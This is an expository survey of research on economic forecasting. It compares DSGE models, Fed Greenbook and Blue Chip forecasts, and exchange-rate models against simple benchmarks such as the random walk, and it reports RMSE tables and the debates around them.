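In 2007, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the DSGE model that economists test most often. Households in the model choose how much to work, consume and invest, and they dislike falling below the consumption they are used to. Only some firms can choose a new price in any quarter, and the others adjust their prices partly in line with past inflation. Unions set wages under the same restriction. A central bank sets the interest rate by a rule.

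Two of the model's equations, slightly simplified, show how it produces an inflation forecast. Every variable is a deviation from its long-run value, and E means "expected":

π(t) = a·π(t−1) + b·E[π(t+1)] + k·cost(t) + price shock

R(t) = ρ·R(t−1) + (1−ρ)·[ψ₁·π(t) + ψ₂·gap(t)] + policy shock

The first is a Phillips curve, in which inflation depends on past inflation, expected inflation, and firms' cost of producing a little more, which rises when the economy is busy. The second is the central bank's rule for setting the interest rate, R. The gap is the difference between actual output and what output would be if prices and wages adjusted freely. Smets and Wouters started from a belief that ψ₁ is about 1.5, which would mean that a lasting one-point rise in inflation eventually raises the interest rate by 1.5 points.

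The model uses seven quarterly US series: growth in real GDP per person, consumption, investment and real wages, along with hours worked, inflation in the GDP price index and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Fed controls. It also has seven kinds of shock, including shocks to technology, government spending and the efficiency of investment. Economists estimate 36 parameters, 17 of which describe the shocks, and fix another five in advance. Because of the theory, the model has far fewer parameters to estimate than a four-lag VAR of the same seven series, which has 203 coefficients.

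To make a forecast, the economist first uses the data to infer which shocks have recently hit the economy and how far each variable is from its long-run path. The forecast assumes that future shocks average zero. A variable's forecast h periods ahead is its long-run value plus the remaining effect of today's deviations, which are multiplied by a matrix raised to the power h, just as an AR(1) multiplies y(t) by φʰ. The deviations fade as h grows, so a forecast two years ahead depends heavily on the long-run values the economist has estimated or assumed.

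Smets and Wouters reported that their DSGE model forecast better than VARs and Bayesian VARs on the same series from 1990 to 2004, although they used revised data. Edge, Kiley and Laforte tested the Federal Reserve Board's own DSGE model over 1996 to 2002 and found that its forecasts were competitive with the Greenbook's, and often better. Central banks began to take DSGE models seriously as forecasting tools because of such results.

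### How much the forecasts explained

Those studies compared forecasts with one another. Edge and Gürkaynak, in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), also asked how good the best forecasts were. For each Greenbook date, they re-estimated the Smets-Wouters model and a Bayesian VAR on the data available at the time, going back to 1965, and forecast up to eight quarters, with the current quarter as the first horizon. The 104 forecasts, two per quarter, run from January 1992 to the end of 2004. They stop there because the Fed keeps the Greenbook secret for about five years.

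The DSGE model had the lowest RMSE of the three for inflation and GDP growth, except for inflation at very short horizons, where the Greenbook's was lowest. Edge and Gürkaynak then regressed the outcomes on each set of forecasts, as Breitung and Knüppel later did in their regression test. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted line explains. Inflation and GDP growth are quarterly rates.

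| Variable | Forecast | Current quarter | One quarter later | Three quarters later | Five quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | DSGE model | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Inflation | Bayesian VAR | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Inflation | Greenbook | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GDP growth | DSGE model | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| GDP growth | Bayesian VAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
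| GDP growth | Greenbook | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Interest rate, level | DSGE model | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Interest rate, level | Bayesian VAR | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Interest rate, level | Greenbook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Interest rate, change | DSGE model | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Interest rate, change | Bayesian VAR | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Interest rate, change | Greenbook | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

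The staff's Greenbook forecast of inflation in the current quarter explained about half of its variation, but their forecast for the next quarter explained only 8 per cent, and the DSGE model's explained none. These figures overstate how accurate the forecasts were, because the regression corrects each one for its average bias and for moving too much or too little, which a policymaker at the time could not have done. The Greenbook forecast for five quarters after the current one explained 6 per cent, but this is not evidence of skill, because the slope was negative. Inflation tended to be lower when the staff forecast that it would be higher.

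For GDP growth, the DSGE model explained 6 to 9 per cent of the variation at every horizon shown, more than its rivals did beyond the current quarter. When it predicted growth one point above normal, growth was typically about half a point above normal, but that estimate is imprecise and was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level beyond the current quarter. The model may have been at a disadvantage because it forecasts GDP per person, and the official population series jumps when the statistical agency adds newly counted people in a single quarter without revising the past. Edge and Gürkaynak noticed the jumps only after spending about two months re-estimating the models more than 300 times.

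All three methods seem impressive at forecasting the level of interest rates, mainly because the rate changes slowly and today's level is a good guide to next year's. Most of this apparent skill disappears when they forecast the change in the rate, which is harder. The Greenbook is still excellent for the current quarter and good for the next, which is unsurprising because the staff work for the people who set the rate. Three quarters after the current one, it explained 3 per cent of the variation, against 16 or 17 per cent for the two models. Its score is low partly because, by convention, the staff assume a path for interest rates and build their forecast around it.

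### A constant and a random walk

Edge and Gürkaynak added two simple forecasts, a random walk and a constant. The constant was the variable's actual mean over the forecast period, or zero for changes in the interest rate. It was about as accurate as the DSGE model, the Bayesian VAR and the Greenbook, and often more accurate. The DSGE model usually beat the random walk, and the difference was statistically significant for GDP growth and, at most horizons, for inflation.

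However, the random walk was fairly easy to beat for inflation, because it relies on a single quarter's rate. The trend and noise variances that Stock and Watson estimated for 1984 to 2004 imply that, for inflation in the single quarter four quarters ahead, the random walk's RMSE is about 13 per cent larger than that of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. Beating the random walk therefore does not prove that the DSGE model would have beaten the best simple rule of the period.

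The constant, on the other hand, was unfairly strong. No forecaster in 1992 knew what inflation would average over the next 14 years. The regressions imply that it was about 1.9 per cent a year, far below the average since 1965. Christopher Sims of Princeton University, who commented on the article when it appeared, objected that a forecast is poor only if some feasible alternative would have been better. He argued that the constant won on inflation because it used future data to eliminate bias. The objection is weaker for GDP growth, because the average a forecaster could have calculated in 1992 was probably much closer to the average over the next 14 years.

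Edge and Gürkaynak also considered the model's inflation forecast too uncertain to be very useful. Its RMSE for the sixth quarter was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, so a 95 per cent interval was 3.6 points wide. Sims replied that inflation is simply that uncertain, and that policymakers need to know it. In October 2010, the Swedish central bank published a 90 per cent interval for consumer price inflation six quarters ahead that was about 4.8 points wide.

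### Whether a good model should forecast well

Edge and Gürkaynak argued that even a correct model would forecast inflation no better than a constant if the central bank responded strongly whenever it expected inflation to rise, because the policy would remove the predictable movements and leave only surprises. They conceded that the argument is not exact for the Smets-Wouters model, where wages and prices are both sticky and stabilising inflation completely is not the best policy. They also conceded that a "wrong" model, in which inflation is just a constant plus noise, would imply the same result. They therefore did not conclude that the DSGE model was wrong, since in their view forecast accuracy in a calm period cannot distinguish good models from bad ones.

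Ricardo Reis of Columbia University, the other commentator, was unconvinced. Inflation and output fell sharply after 2008, and the model's errors were large and persistent. If good policy had made the economy unpredictable, it would have to have become ineffective quite suddenly. Reis thought it more likely that larger shocks had exposed the model's faults. He also described the model as worse than the random walk, but in the published results it usually did better.

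Sims defended the model more strongly than its testers had. Interest rates moved predictably in this period, and the DSGE model and the Bayesian VAR both captured some of that movement. Interest rates strongly affect output and inflation in the DSGE model. If it had got those effects wrong, the predictable movements in rates would have led it to forecast swings in GDP and inflation that did not happen. It forecast stability instead, and Sims credited that to a correct account of how policy responds to the economy and steadies it. His explanation is plausible, but a forecaster who ignored interest rates and assumed stability would have predicted GDP and inflation just as well.

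A more direct check is to compare the model's forecast errors with the errors it would make if it were true. *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2012) reports that Edward Herbst and Schorfheide did this by simulating data from the estimated model and forecasting the simulated data. For the Smets-Wouters model, the real errors for inflation and interest rates were within the range that the simulations produced. The real errors for output growth were smaller than the model implied, possibly because it exaggerates how volatile output is, so these small errors partly count against the model.

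Reis also doubted that unconditional forecasting was the right test. He used the model to estimate what would have happened if the Fed had not cut interest rates after the attacks of September 2001. In the model, quarterly inflation in the second quarter of 2003 would have been close to zero instead of 0.3 per cent. Economists can explain why the model produces this result, but they can't check it by comparing RMSEs, because nobody observed the economy without those rate cuts.

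### How much hindsight the model contains

Re-estimating a model on old data does not make its forecasts equivalent to ones made at the time. The Smets-Wouters model's forecasts combined parameters from the 1990s with equations from the 2000s. Reis pointed out that economists had chosen the model's structure after about 20 years of adjusting such models to fit the data, including data from the period it was supposed to forecast.

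The starting beliefs about the parameters, or priors, raise the same problem. Smets and Wouters assumed that long-run inflation was close to 2.5 per cent a year, with a prior so tight that the data could change the estimate only slightly, and their model estimates it at 2.7 to 3.0 per cent. When Del Negro and Schorfheide used a looser prior centred on 3 per cent, the estimate rose to between 4 and 5 per cent, because the data include the 1970s. Forecasts several quarters ahead became less accurate, especially for inflation. Much of the original model's accuracy on inflation therefore came from a belief that would have been much harder to justify in 1992 than in 2007.

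They also found a remedy that a forecaster could have used at the time. They let the central bank's inflation target drift and gave the model the average inflation rate that professional forecasters expected over the next ten years. With the loose prior on long-run inflation, this version was slightly more accurate than the original. Its strength comes from using a survey for long-run inflation, as does that of Faust and Wright's glide path.

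The equivalent change for growth, adding professional forecasts of ten-year growth, raised the RMSE for quarterly output growth from 0.58 to 0.74 percentage points in the current quarter and from 0.67 to 0.86 in the eighth. The forecasters had been too optimistic, which made the model's forecasts too optimistic as well.

### Against private forecasters and autoregressions

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested the Smets-Wouters model against the Blue Chip survey, a monthly poll of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms, using real-time data for 1992 to 2011. The survey was more accurate in the short run for output growth and inflation, and the model was more accurate from the fifth quarter to the eighth, counting the current quarter as the first. Against the Greenbook from 1992 to 2004, the model was more accurate at every horizon except the current quarter, though mostly by small margins.

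The nowcasting gap reflects a difference in information. Del Negro and Schorfheide used surveys taken late in each quarter, when forecasters had already seen monthly data on employment, prices and spending, whereas the model used only data from complete quarters. When they gave the model the survey's nowcasts, its RMSE for output growth in the current quarter fell from 0.58 to 0.43, about the same as the survey's. The nowcasts made essentially no difference to output forecasts beyond the current quarter. They improved interest rate forecasts for longer, reducing the RMSE at the fourth horizon from 0.35 to 0.31.

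Del Negro and Schorfheide also compared the errors reported in earlier DSGE studies with those of a simple AR(2) estimated on the same data. At the first horizon, the DSGE models were about as good as the AR(2) on output growth and generally worse on inflation and interest rates. At four quarters, more than half of them beat it on output growth and about half did on inflation and interest rates. The DSGE models thus did relatively better at the longer horizon, though mostly by catching up with a basic benchmark. Del Negro and Schorfheide caution that a time-series model designed for one variable can still forecast that variable better.

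Results over a whole period can also depend on a few unusual quarters, as they do for GDP growth generally. Del Negro and Schorfheide tried a version of the model that includes borrowing by firms and uses the gap between corporate and government bond yields. In January 2009, using interest rates and the yield gap from the quarter that had just ended, this version estimated that quarter's output growth at about −1.3 per cent. The Blue Chip forecasters gave a similar estimate, and actual growth was about −1.7 per cent. The version without firms' borrowing, which did not have those data, predicted growth of 0.5 per cent. Yet over the full period, the version without borrowing was more accurate four quarters ahead.

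Borrowing frictions also helped forecasts after the crisis. Cai, Del Negro and Giannoni report that the New York Fed's DSGE model, which includes these frictions, forecast about as accurately as private forecasters. Its output growth forecasts were notably better than the median projections of the Fed's policymakers because the frictions implied a slow recovery.

### Results by variable and horizon

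Del Negro and Schorfheide suggested making the DSGE model the standard benchmark for other forecasts. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested that idea on real-time data for 1992 to 2007, with a corrected population series. They estimated every model on the latest 20 years of data. The table gives the DSGE model's RMSE in quarterly percentage points and the other models' RMSEs relative to it, so a figure below 1 means that the other model was more accurate. Horizon 1 is the first quarter without data. The autoregression and the VAR have at most two lags, and the VAR has three variables: output growth, inflation and the interest rate.

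| Variable | Horizon | DSGE model, RMSE | Autoregression | Random walk | Three-variable VAR | Seven-variable Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Output growth | 4 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Output growth | 8 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2.66 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
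| Inflation | 8 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 1.56 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 8.99 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 2.68 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.72 |

For output growth, the autoregression was slightly better at the first horizon and the DSGE model was better at most later ones, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For inflation, the DSGE model was a little better at first, but by the fourth quarter the autoregression's RMSE was 17 per cent smaller, a significant difference. For interest rates, the random walk matched the DSGE model at every horizon.

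The Bayesian VAR that Smets and Wouters had used as their benchmark did very badly. Its RMSE in forecasting the current quarter's federal funds rate was 8.99 times the DSGE model's, which means an average error of about 4 percentage points at an annual rate. The Fed usually changes that rate by a quarter or half a point at a time, so the benchmark must have been badly set up. Sims had made a related complaint about the Bayesian VAR in Edge and Gürkaynak's test. Smets and Wouters had set the strength of the prior, which restrains the VAR's many coefficients, to default values without checking that these suited the data. Part of the DSGE model's early reputation therefore came from beating a weak benchmark.

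The autoregression's advantage on inflation also depends on the estimation sample. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used all the data available at each date instead of the latest 20 years, its relative RMSE rose from 0.83 to 1.18 at four quarters and from 0.88 to 1.55 at eight. They describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, but with the longer sample the autoregression no longer forecasts inflation more accurately.

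The two exercises may also differ in some other way. A random walk has no coefficients to estimate, so its error should not depend on the estimation period. Yet the published ratios imply that its RMSE for inflation at four quarters was about 0.22 in one exercise and 0.29 in the other. The safest reading is that neither the DSGE model nor the autoregression was reliably better at forecasting inflation in these years.

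The ranking also changed over time. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts became worse relative to the simpler models' toward the end of the period, around when the data Smets and Wouters had used to design the model ran out. This fits Reis's point about hindsight, but the period between the model's design and the financial crisis is too short to settle the matter. For output growth, the DSGE model did better in the later years than in the 1990s.

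### The Greenbook against univariate models

Atkeson and Ohanian found that the staff's inflation forecasts were no better than carrying last year's rate forward. Chang and Hanson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee*, extended the comparison to ten variables, including consumption, investment, trade, inventories and unemployment, using Greenbook forecasts from 1997 to 2008. They used three univariate benchmarks: a random walk, an AR(1), and an average of several standard time-series models, weighted by how well each fits the data.

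The staff's Greenbook forecasts were significantly more accurate than the three benchmarks less than one quarter ahead. By one year ahead, at least one benchmark was typically as accurate as the Greenbook. The staff did relatively well on consumption and unemployment, and poorly on inventories, government spending and inflation.

The comparison somewhat favours the benchmarks, because Chang and Hanson could see afterwards which of the three had done best, while a forecaster has to choose one in advance. Still, all three are easy to program, and the Greenbook is the work of a large staff with far more information. The staff's advantage lies mostly in knowing the present state of the economy, which agrees with Edge and Gürkaynak's results for inflation.

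### Staff forecasts against private forecasts

Older research was much more favourable to the staff. In 2000, Christina and David Romer found that the staff's Greenbook inflation forecasts were substantially more accurate than private ones, even up to eight quarters ahead. They argued that the staff had information that private forecasters lacked. Edge and Gürkaynak attribute the difference from their own results to the period studied. The Romers' data cover years when inflation swung widely, so there were large movements to predict, whereas inflation after 1992 mostly fluctuated around a constant.

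Later studies disagree about how long the advantage lasted. D'Agostino and Whelan extended the comparison with private forecasts to 2001 and found that the staff's advantage had eroded, while output and inflation had become harder for everyone to forecast. Ekşi, Orman and Taş (2017) found that the Greenbook remained better than commercial forecasts at every horizon from 1974 to 2009, though the gap had narrowed at longer horizons.

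The Dallas Fed's *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* (Chudik and Martínez García, 2026) covers the longest recent period. It compares 318 staff forecasts made from July 1980 to December 2019 with the Blue Chip forecasts of the same month. The forecasts are of CPI inflation over the next four quarters. All figures are in percentage points, except the mean squared errors. An error is actual inflation minus the forecast, so it is positive when inflation was higher than expected.

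| Measure | Fed staff | Blue Chip | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| 5th percentile of errors | −2.63 | −2.61 | −2.51 |
| 10th percentile of errors | −1.84 | −2.04 | −1.93 |
| 90th percentile of errors | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 95th percentile of errors | 2.17 | 1.60 | 1.87 |

The staff's mean squared error was 3 per cent larger than the Blue Chip survey's, which makes its RMSE less than 2 per cent larger. The comparison slightly favours the staff, because the Blue Chip survey often comes out a few days earlier in the month. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, since 318 overlapping forecasts over 39 years contain only about 39 separate four-quarter periods.

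The two forecasts differ more in their worst misses. When inflation turned out much higher than expected, the staff's errors were about a third larger than the private forecasters'. The staff's forecasts moved more sharply and departed more readily from recent inflation. This was sometimes a mistake, as in the early 2000s, when they diverged from private forecasts during a scare about falling prices. In rolling averages over 100 forecasts, the staff were more accurate in the earlier years, as the Romers had found, but the private forecasters were generally more accurate from the early 2000s on.

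The staff forecast was about as accurate as the private one, but it still contained some information that the private forecast lacked. The three mean squared errors in the table imply that the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.92, so the staff and the private forecasters mostly made the same mistakes. The mean squared errors also imply that the most accurate weighted average would have put roughly 40 per cent of the weight on the staff forecast. This may be part of why Ekşi and his co-authors, who estimated how much weight each forecast deserved in a combination, reached a more favourable conclusion about the staff forecast. However, even the best weights would have lowered the Blue Chip RMSE by only about 1 per cent.

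## Exchange rates: economic models against the random walk

The standard simple forecast for an exchange rate is that it will stay where it is. Economic models have arguably had more trouble beating this forecast than beating the simple forecasts for the other variables covered so far. No model has reliably beaten it up to a year ahead, although models have occasionally done so several years ahead and now explain past movements much better than they used to.

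Exchange rates are available immediately and are not revised, so forecasters don't need a nowcast. A one-month-ahead forecast here is for one month after the latest figure.

### Three monetary models

The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and economists soon had models to explain their movements. An exchange rate is the price of one country's money in terms of another's, so in these models it depends mainly on how much of each money exists and how much people want to hold. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them, all special cases of one equation:

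s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(πᵉ − πᵉ*) + a₅TB + a₆TB* + error

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, πᵉ is expected long-run inflation, and TB is the accumulated trade balance. An asterisk marks the foreign country's variables. All three models imply that a₁ is 1, so a 10 per cent rise in the US money supply relative to the foreign one raises the price of foreign currency by about 10 per cent.

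- The flexible-price model of Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson assumes purchasing power parity, meaning that the exchange rate always moves to offset differences in price levels. It sets a₄, a₅ and a₆ to zero.
- The sticky-price model of Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel lets prices adjust slowly, so the exchange rate can depart from parity for a while. It sets only a₅ and a₆ to zero.
- The model of Peter Hooper and John Morton also has sticky prices, but it keeps the trade balances, which can shift the exchange rate's long-run level.

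Meese and Rogoff also tested six univariate methods, a random walk with drift (which adds the average past monthly change), a VAR of the exchange rate and the models' explanatory variables, and the forward rate, which is the price banks agree on today for exchanging currencies on a later date.

### The results up to a year ahead

Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. Their monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. They forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, first using data up to November 1976 and then re-estimating every model each month.

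In Meese and Rogoff's main comparison, no economic model, autoregression or VAR had a lower RMSE than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. The forward rate beat the random walk only for the mark at 12 months. The table shows a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. They tried it because US money demand had become unstable, and the results were similar. The random walk's RMSE is approximately a percentage.

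| Dollar against | Months ahead | Random walk, RMSE | Flexible-price, relative RMSE | Sticky-price, relative RMSE | Hooper-Morton, relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Mark | 6 | 8.71 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Yen | 6 | 11.58 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
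| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Pound | 6 | 6.45 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| Ten currencies | 6 | 6.09 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The random walk was not a good forecast in absolute terms, with a typical error of 18 per cent for the yen a year ahead. But the best economic model only tied with it, one month ahead for the yen and the pound.

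Meese and Rogoff tried many other versions, and a few beat the random walk. One autoregression, fitted after removing a time trend, cut the yen's 12-month RMSE by 4.8 points, about a quarter. The Hooper-Morton model with a different measure of expected inflation reduced the 12-month RMSE for the ten-currency average by 2 points. Neither improvement carried over to the other currencies. The forecasts span less than five years and so cover fewer than five separate 12-month periods, which means a few wins among so many attempts could easily be luck. Having so few separate periods also makes the random walk's lead at 12 months less certain than the number of comparisons suggests.

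### Models that knew the future

The economic models had a large advantage in this test. Using one to forecast the exchange rate a year ahead normally requires forecasts of money supplies, incomes and interest rates, but Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual later values. The early Keynesian models probably benefited from similar help on government spending. The exchange rate models still did worse than the random walk, so their failure could not be blamed on the difficulty of predicting money or income.

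Later claims that exchange rate models work often rest on a different kind of test from Meese and Rogoff's, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

| Test | Data used to estimate the coefficients | Values used for money, income and interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | The whole period, including the months to be explained | Actual values in those months |
| Out-of-sample fit | Earlier months only | Actual values in the months to be explained |
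| Forecast | Earlier months only | Values known on the forecast date, or predictions from them |

The three models had fit the data reasonably well in sample. Meese and Rogoff mainly tested out-of-sample fit, which is harder than in-sample fit but should usually be easier than forecasting. It may not be easier if the factors missing from the equation tend to push the exchange rate in the opposite direction from money and income, because knowing the actual values of money and income can then mislead.

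The models may also have failed because their coefficients were poorly estimated, since the first forecasts used less than four years of data. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff instead took plausible coefficients from theory and from research on the demand for money, and estimated only the constant. For example, the effect of relative income ranged from 0.5 to 1 in absolute value. The combinations of coefficients gave 150 versions of the flexible-price model, 330 of the sticky-price model and 660 of the Hooper-Morton model.

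Even with the actual values of the explanatory variables, none of the 1,140 versions beat the random walk for the mark, the yen or the pound at any horizon under 12 months. Some did at longer horizons, and at 36 months the best versions of the two sticky-price models had errors about half the size of the random walk's. Meese and Rogoff treated these gains as essentially in-sample, because they had chosen the best versions by looking at the results. When they replaced the actual values with predictions from a vector autoregression, more than 90 per cent of the sticky-price versions did worse than the random walk at every horizon for the pound and the yen.

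They could not say which assumption was at fault. They suspected unstable money demand, but the sticky-price model did no better than the random walk for the pound against the mark or the yen, where US money demand plays no part. It did better for the yen against the mark, with a 12-month RMSE of 16.0 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the random walk. Two years later, in *Was It Real?* (1985), they found that some models beat the random walk over 1980 to 1984, though the improvement came close to statistical significance only for the yen.

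### Predictability over several years

If exchange rates return slowly to the values that fundamentals such as money and income imply, the effect might be invisible over a month but important over several years. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, tested this with a direct regression for each horizon k:

s(t+k) − s(t) = a + β·[f(t) − s(t)] + error

where f(t) = (m − m*) − (y − y*) is the exchange rate's "fundamental value" in a simple monetary model. A positive β means that a currency below its fundamental value tends to rise. The regression uses only information available at date t, so it can produce a real forecast. The slope and the R² both increased with the horizon, and at the longer horizons the out-of-sample forecasts generally beat the random walk.

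A simple case shows why the horizon could matter. Suppose f never changes and the exchange rate closes 5 per cent of the gap each quarter, apart from random shocks. The slope over k quarters is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, and the R² is half of that. One quarter ahead the R² is 0.025, which is hard to distinguish from zero, but sixteen quarters ahead it is 0.28.

However, estimated slopes can also rise with the horizon when nothing is predictable, because any series tends to look as if it returns to its average when that average is estimated from the same data. If the exchange rate is a pure random walk and the fundamental value f is constant, a regression on 80 quarters of data will on average show the rate closing about 7 per cent of its gap from f each quarter. Over 16 quarters, this compounds to a slope of about two-thirds. Overlapping observations also make long-horizon regressions look more reliable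 than they are, since 80 quarters contain only five separate four-year changes.

Mark knew about these problems, so he simulated data in which the exchange rate was unpredictable and used the results to correct his estimates and tests. The dispute then shifted to how to simulate the data. Kilian (1997), in *Exchange rates and Fundamentals*, proposed a different method and found that standard long-horizon tests detect predictability too often when there is none, and are no better than short-horizon tests at detecting it when it is real. He therefore thought that the rising pattern in earlier studies was more likely a fault of the tests. Kilian's *Exchange Rates and Monetary Fundamentals* (1999) reported some evidence that four major exchange rates were predictable, but none that they were more predictable at longer horizons.

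Groen (1999), in *Long horizon predictability of exchange rates*, found that the models' out-of-sample forecasting power was very weak, especially over a longer test period than earlier studies had used. He attributed this to a lack of cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each can wander indefinitely but the gap between them cannot. Without cointegration, nothing pulls the exchange rate and its fundamental value back together, so there is no reason to expect the gap between them to predict later changes in the exchange rate.

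In *Why is it so Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast*, Kilian and Taylor (2001) modelled the exchange rate's pull toward fundamentals as non-linear, weak when the rate is near its fundamental value and stronger when it is far away. They found strong evidence of long-horizon predictability in the data as a whole but argued that forecasters would struggle to exploit it in real time. Large departures are rare, so a forecaster has few examples from which to estimate the pull. Inflation forecasters face a similar difficulty, since Stock and Watson found that unemployment helped predict inflation only when unemployment was far from normal.

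### Why a true model might not forecast

The studies so far treat failure to beat the random walk as evidence against the models. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, argued that the models themselves imply it. They start from the same theory as the monetary models:

1. People hold less money when interest rates are high. Relative money demand is m − m* = (p − p*) + (y − y*) − α(i − i*), where p is the price level, i is the interest rate, and α measures how strongly money demand responds to it.
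2. Under purchasing power parity, s = p − p*.
3. Investors must expect the same return in both currencies, so i − i* = E[s(t+1)] − s(t).
4. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives s(t) = (1−b)·f(t) + b·E[s(t+1)], with b = α/(1+α) and f as in Mark's regression.

The expected exchange rate on the right depends in turn on the one expected after it. Repeating the substitution gives the present-value equation:

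s(t) = (1−b)·{f(t) + b·E[f(t+1)] + b²·E[f(t+2)] + …}

The discount factor b determines how much the distant future matters. If b is 0, only today's fundamentals count, but if b is 0.98, they have a weight of 2 per cent.

Now suppose that fundamentals have a unit root, meaning that shocks to their level never fade away, and that their growth follows an AR(1) with coefficient φ and random shock ε. The equation then becomes:

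s(t) − s(t−1) = [φ(1−b)/(1−bφ)]·[f(t−1) − f(t−2)] + [1/(1−bφ)]·ε(t)

A forecaster could have predicted the first term a quarter earlier, but that term disappears as b approaches 1. With φ = 0.5, a 1 per cent shock eventually raises fundamentals by 2 per cent. If b is 0.98, the exchange rate rises by 1.96 per cent at once, which leaves almost nothing to predict. If b is 0.5, it rises by 1.33 per cent at first and the rest follows later.

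The table applies this to a forecaster who knows the model and its coefficients exactly. The last column gives the approximate number of quarters of data needed to detect the correlation between successive changes at the 5 per cent level.

| Discount factor b | Correlation between successive changes | Best forecast one quarter ahead, RMSE relative to no change | Quarters of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
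| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 1,600 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 40,000 |

Engel and West cite estimates of α between 29 and 60 for quarterly data, which put b at about 0.97 to 0.98. A version in which central banks set interest rates by rule, and respond only slightly to the exchange rate, gives similar values. For most fundamentals, growth in one quarter has a correlation below 0.5 with growth in the next. With these values, even the true model would reduce the RMSE by only about a hundredth of 1 per cent relative to the random walk, and estimation error would easily exceed that gain.

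Efficient markets alone do not produce this result, because they allow exchange rates to change predictably. If US interest rates are 1 percentage point higher than foreign ones, investors should expect the dollar to fall by 1 per cent over a year. But that is only a quarter of a point each quarter, while the quarterly changes in five of the six exchange rates Engel and West studied have standard deviations of more than 5 points.

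The theorem explains why today's data do not help to forecast exchange rates. It does not, by itself, explain Meese and Rogoff's result, because their models also used the later values of the fundamentals. In the example above, anyone who knew next quarter's fundamentals could calculate next quarter's exchange rate exactly. The models still fit poorly out of sample, so either exchange rates also respond to something the measured fundamentals leave out, such as news about the distant future or changes in the return that investors demand for risk, or the equations were wrong in some other way. Engel and West allow for unobserved fundamentals, but they concede that if these follow a random walk and dominate the exchange rate, the rate would be unpredictable whatever the value of b.

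If exchange rates reflect expectations about fundamentals, they should help predict fundamentals. Engel and West tested this for the dollar against the currencies of the other six G7 countries from 1974 to 2001, using six measures of fundamentals for each. The exchange rate was a significant predictor at the 10 per cent level in 12 of 36 cases, when about four would be expected by chance. The evidence was strongest for relative prices, and there was none for Canada or the United Kingdom. Engel and West call the link modest. All of these tests are in-sample. They also found little sign of cointegration between exchange rates and fundamentals, which supports Groen's objection to long-horizon forecasts.

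The assumption that the discount factor b is close to 1 is also disputed. Kano argues in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that, in a complete two-country model where fundamentals respond to the exchange rate, a discount factor of 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

### Retests and the improvement in fit

Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the following decade of research and ran new tests. She concluded that whether exchange rates are predictable depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the method of evaluation. Predictability was clearest in linear models with few estimated coefficients, and when the predictors were net foreign assets (what a country owns abroad minus what it owes) or the variables in a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the output gap.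 The random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat.

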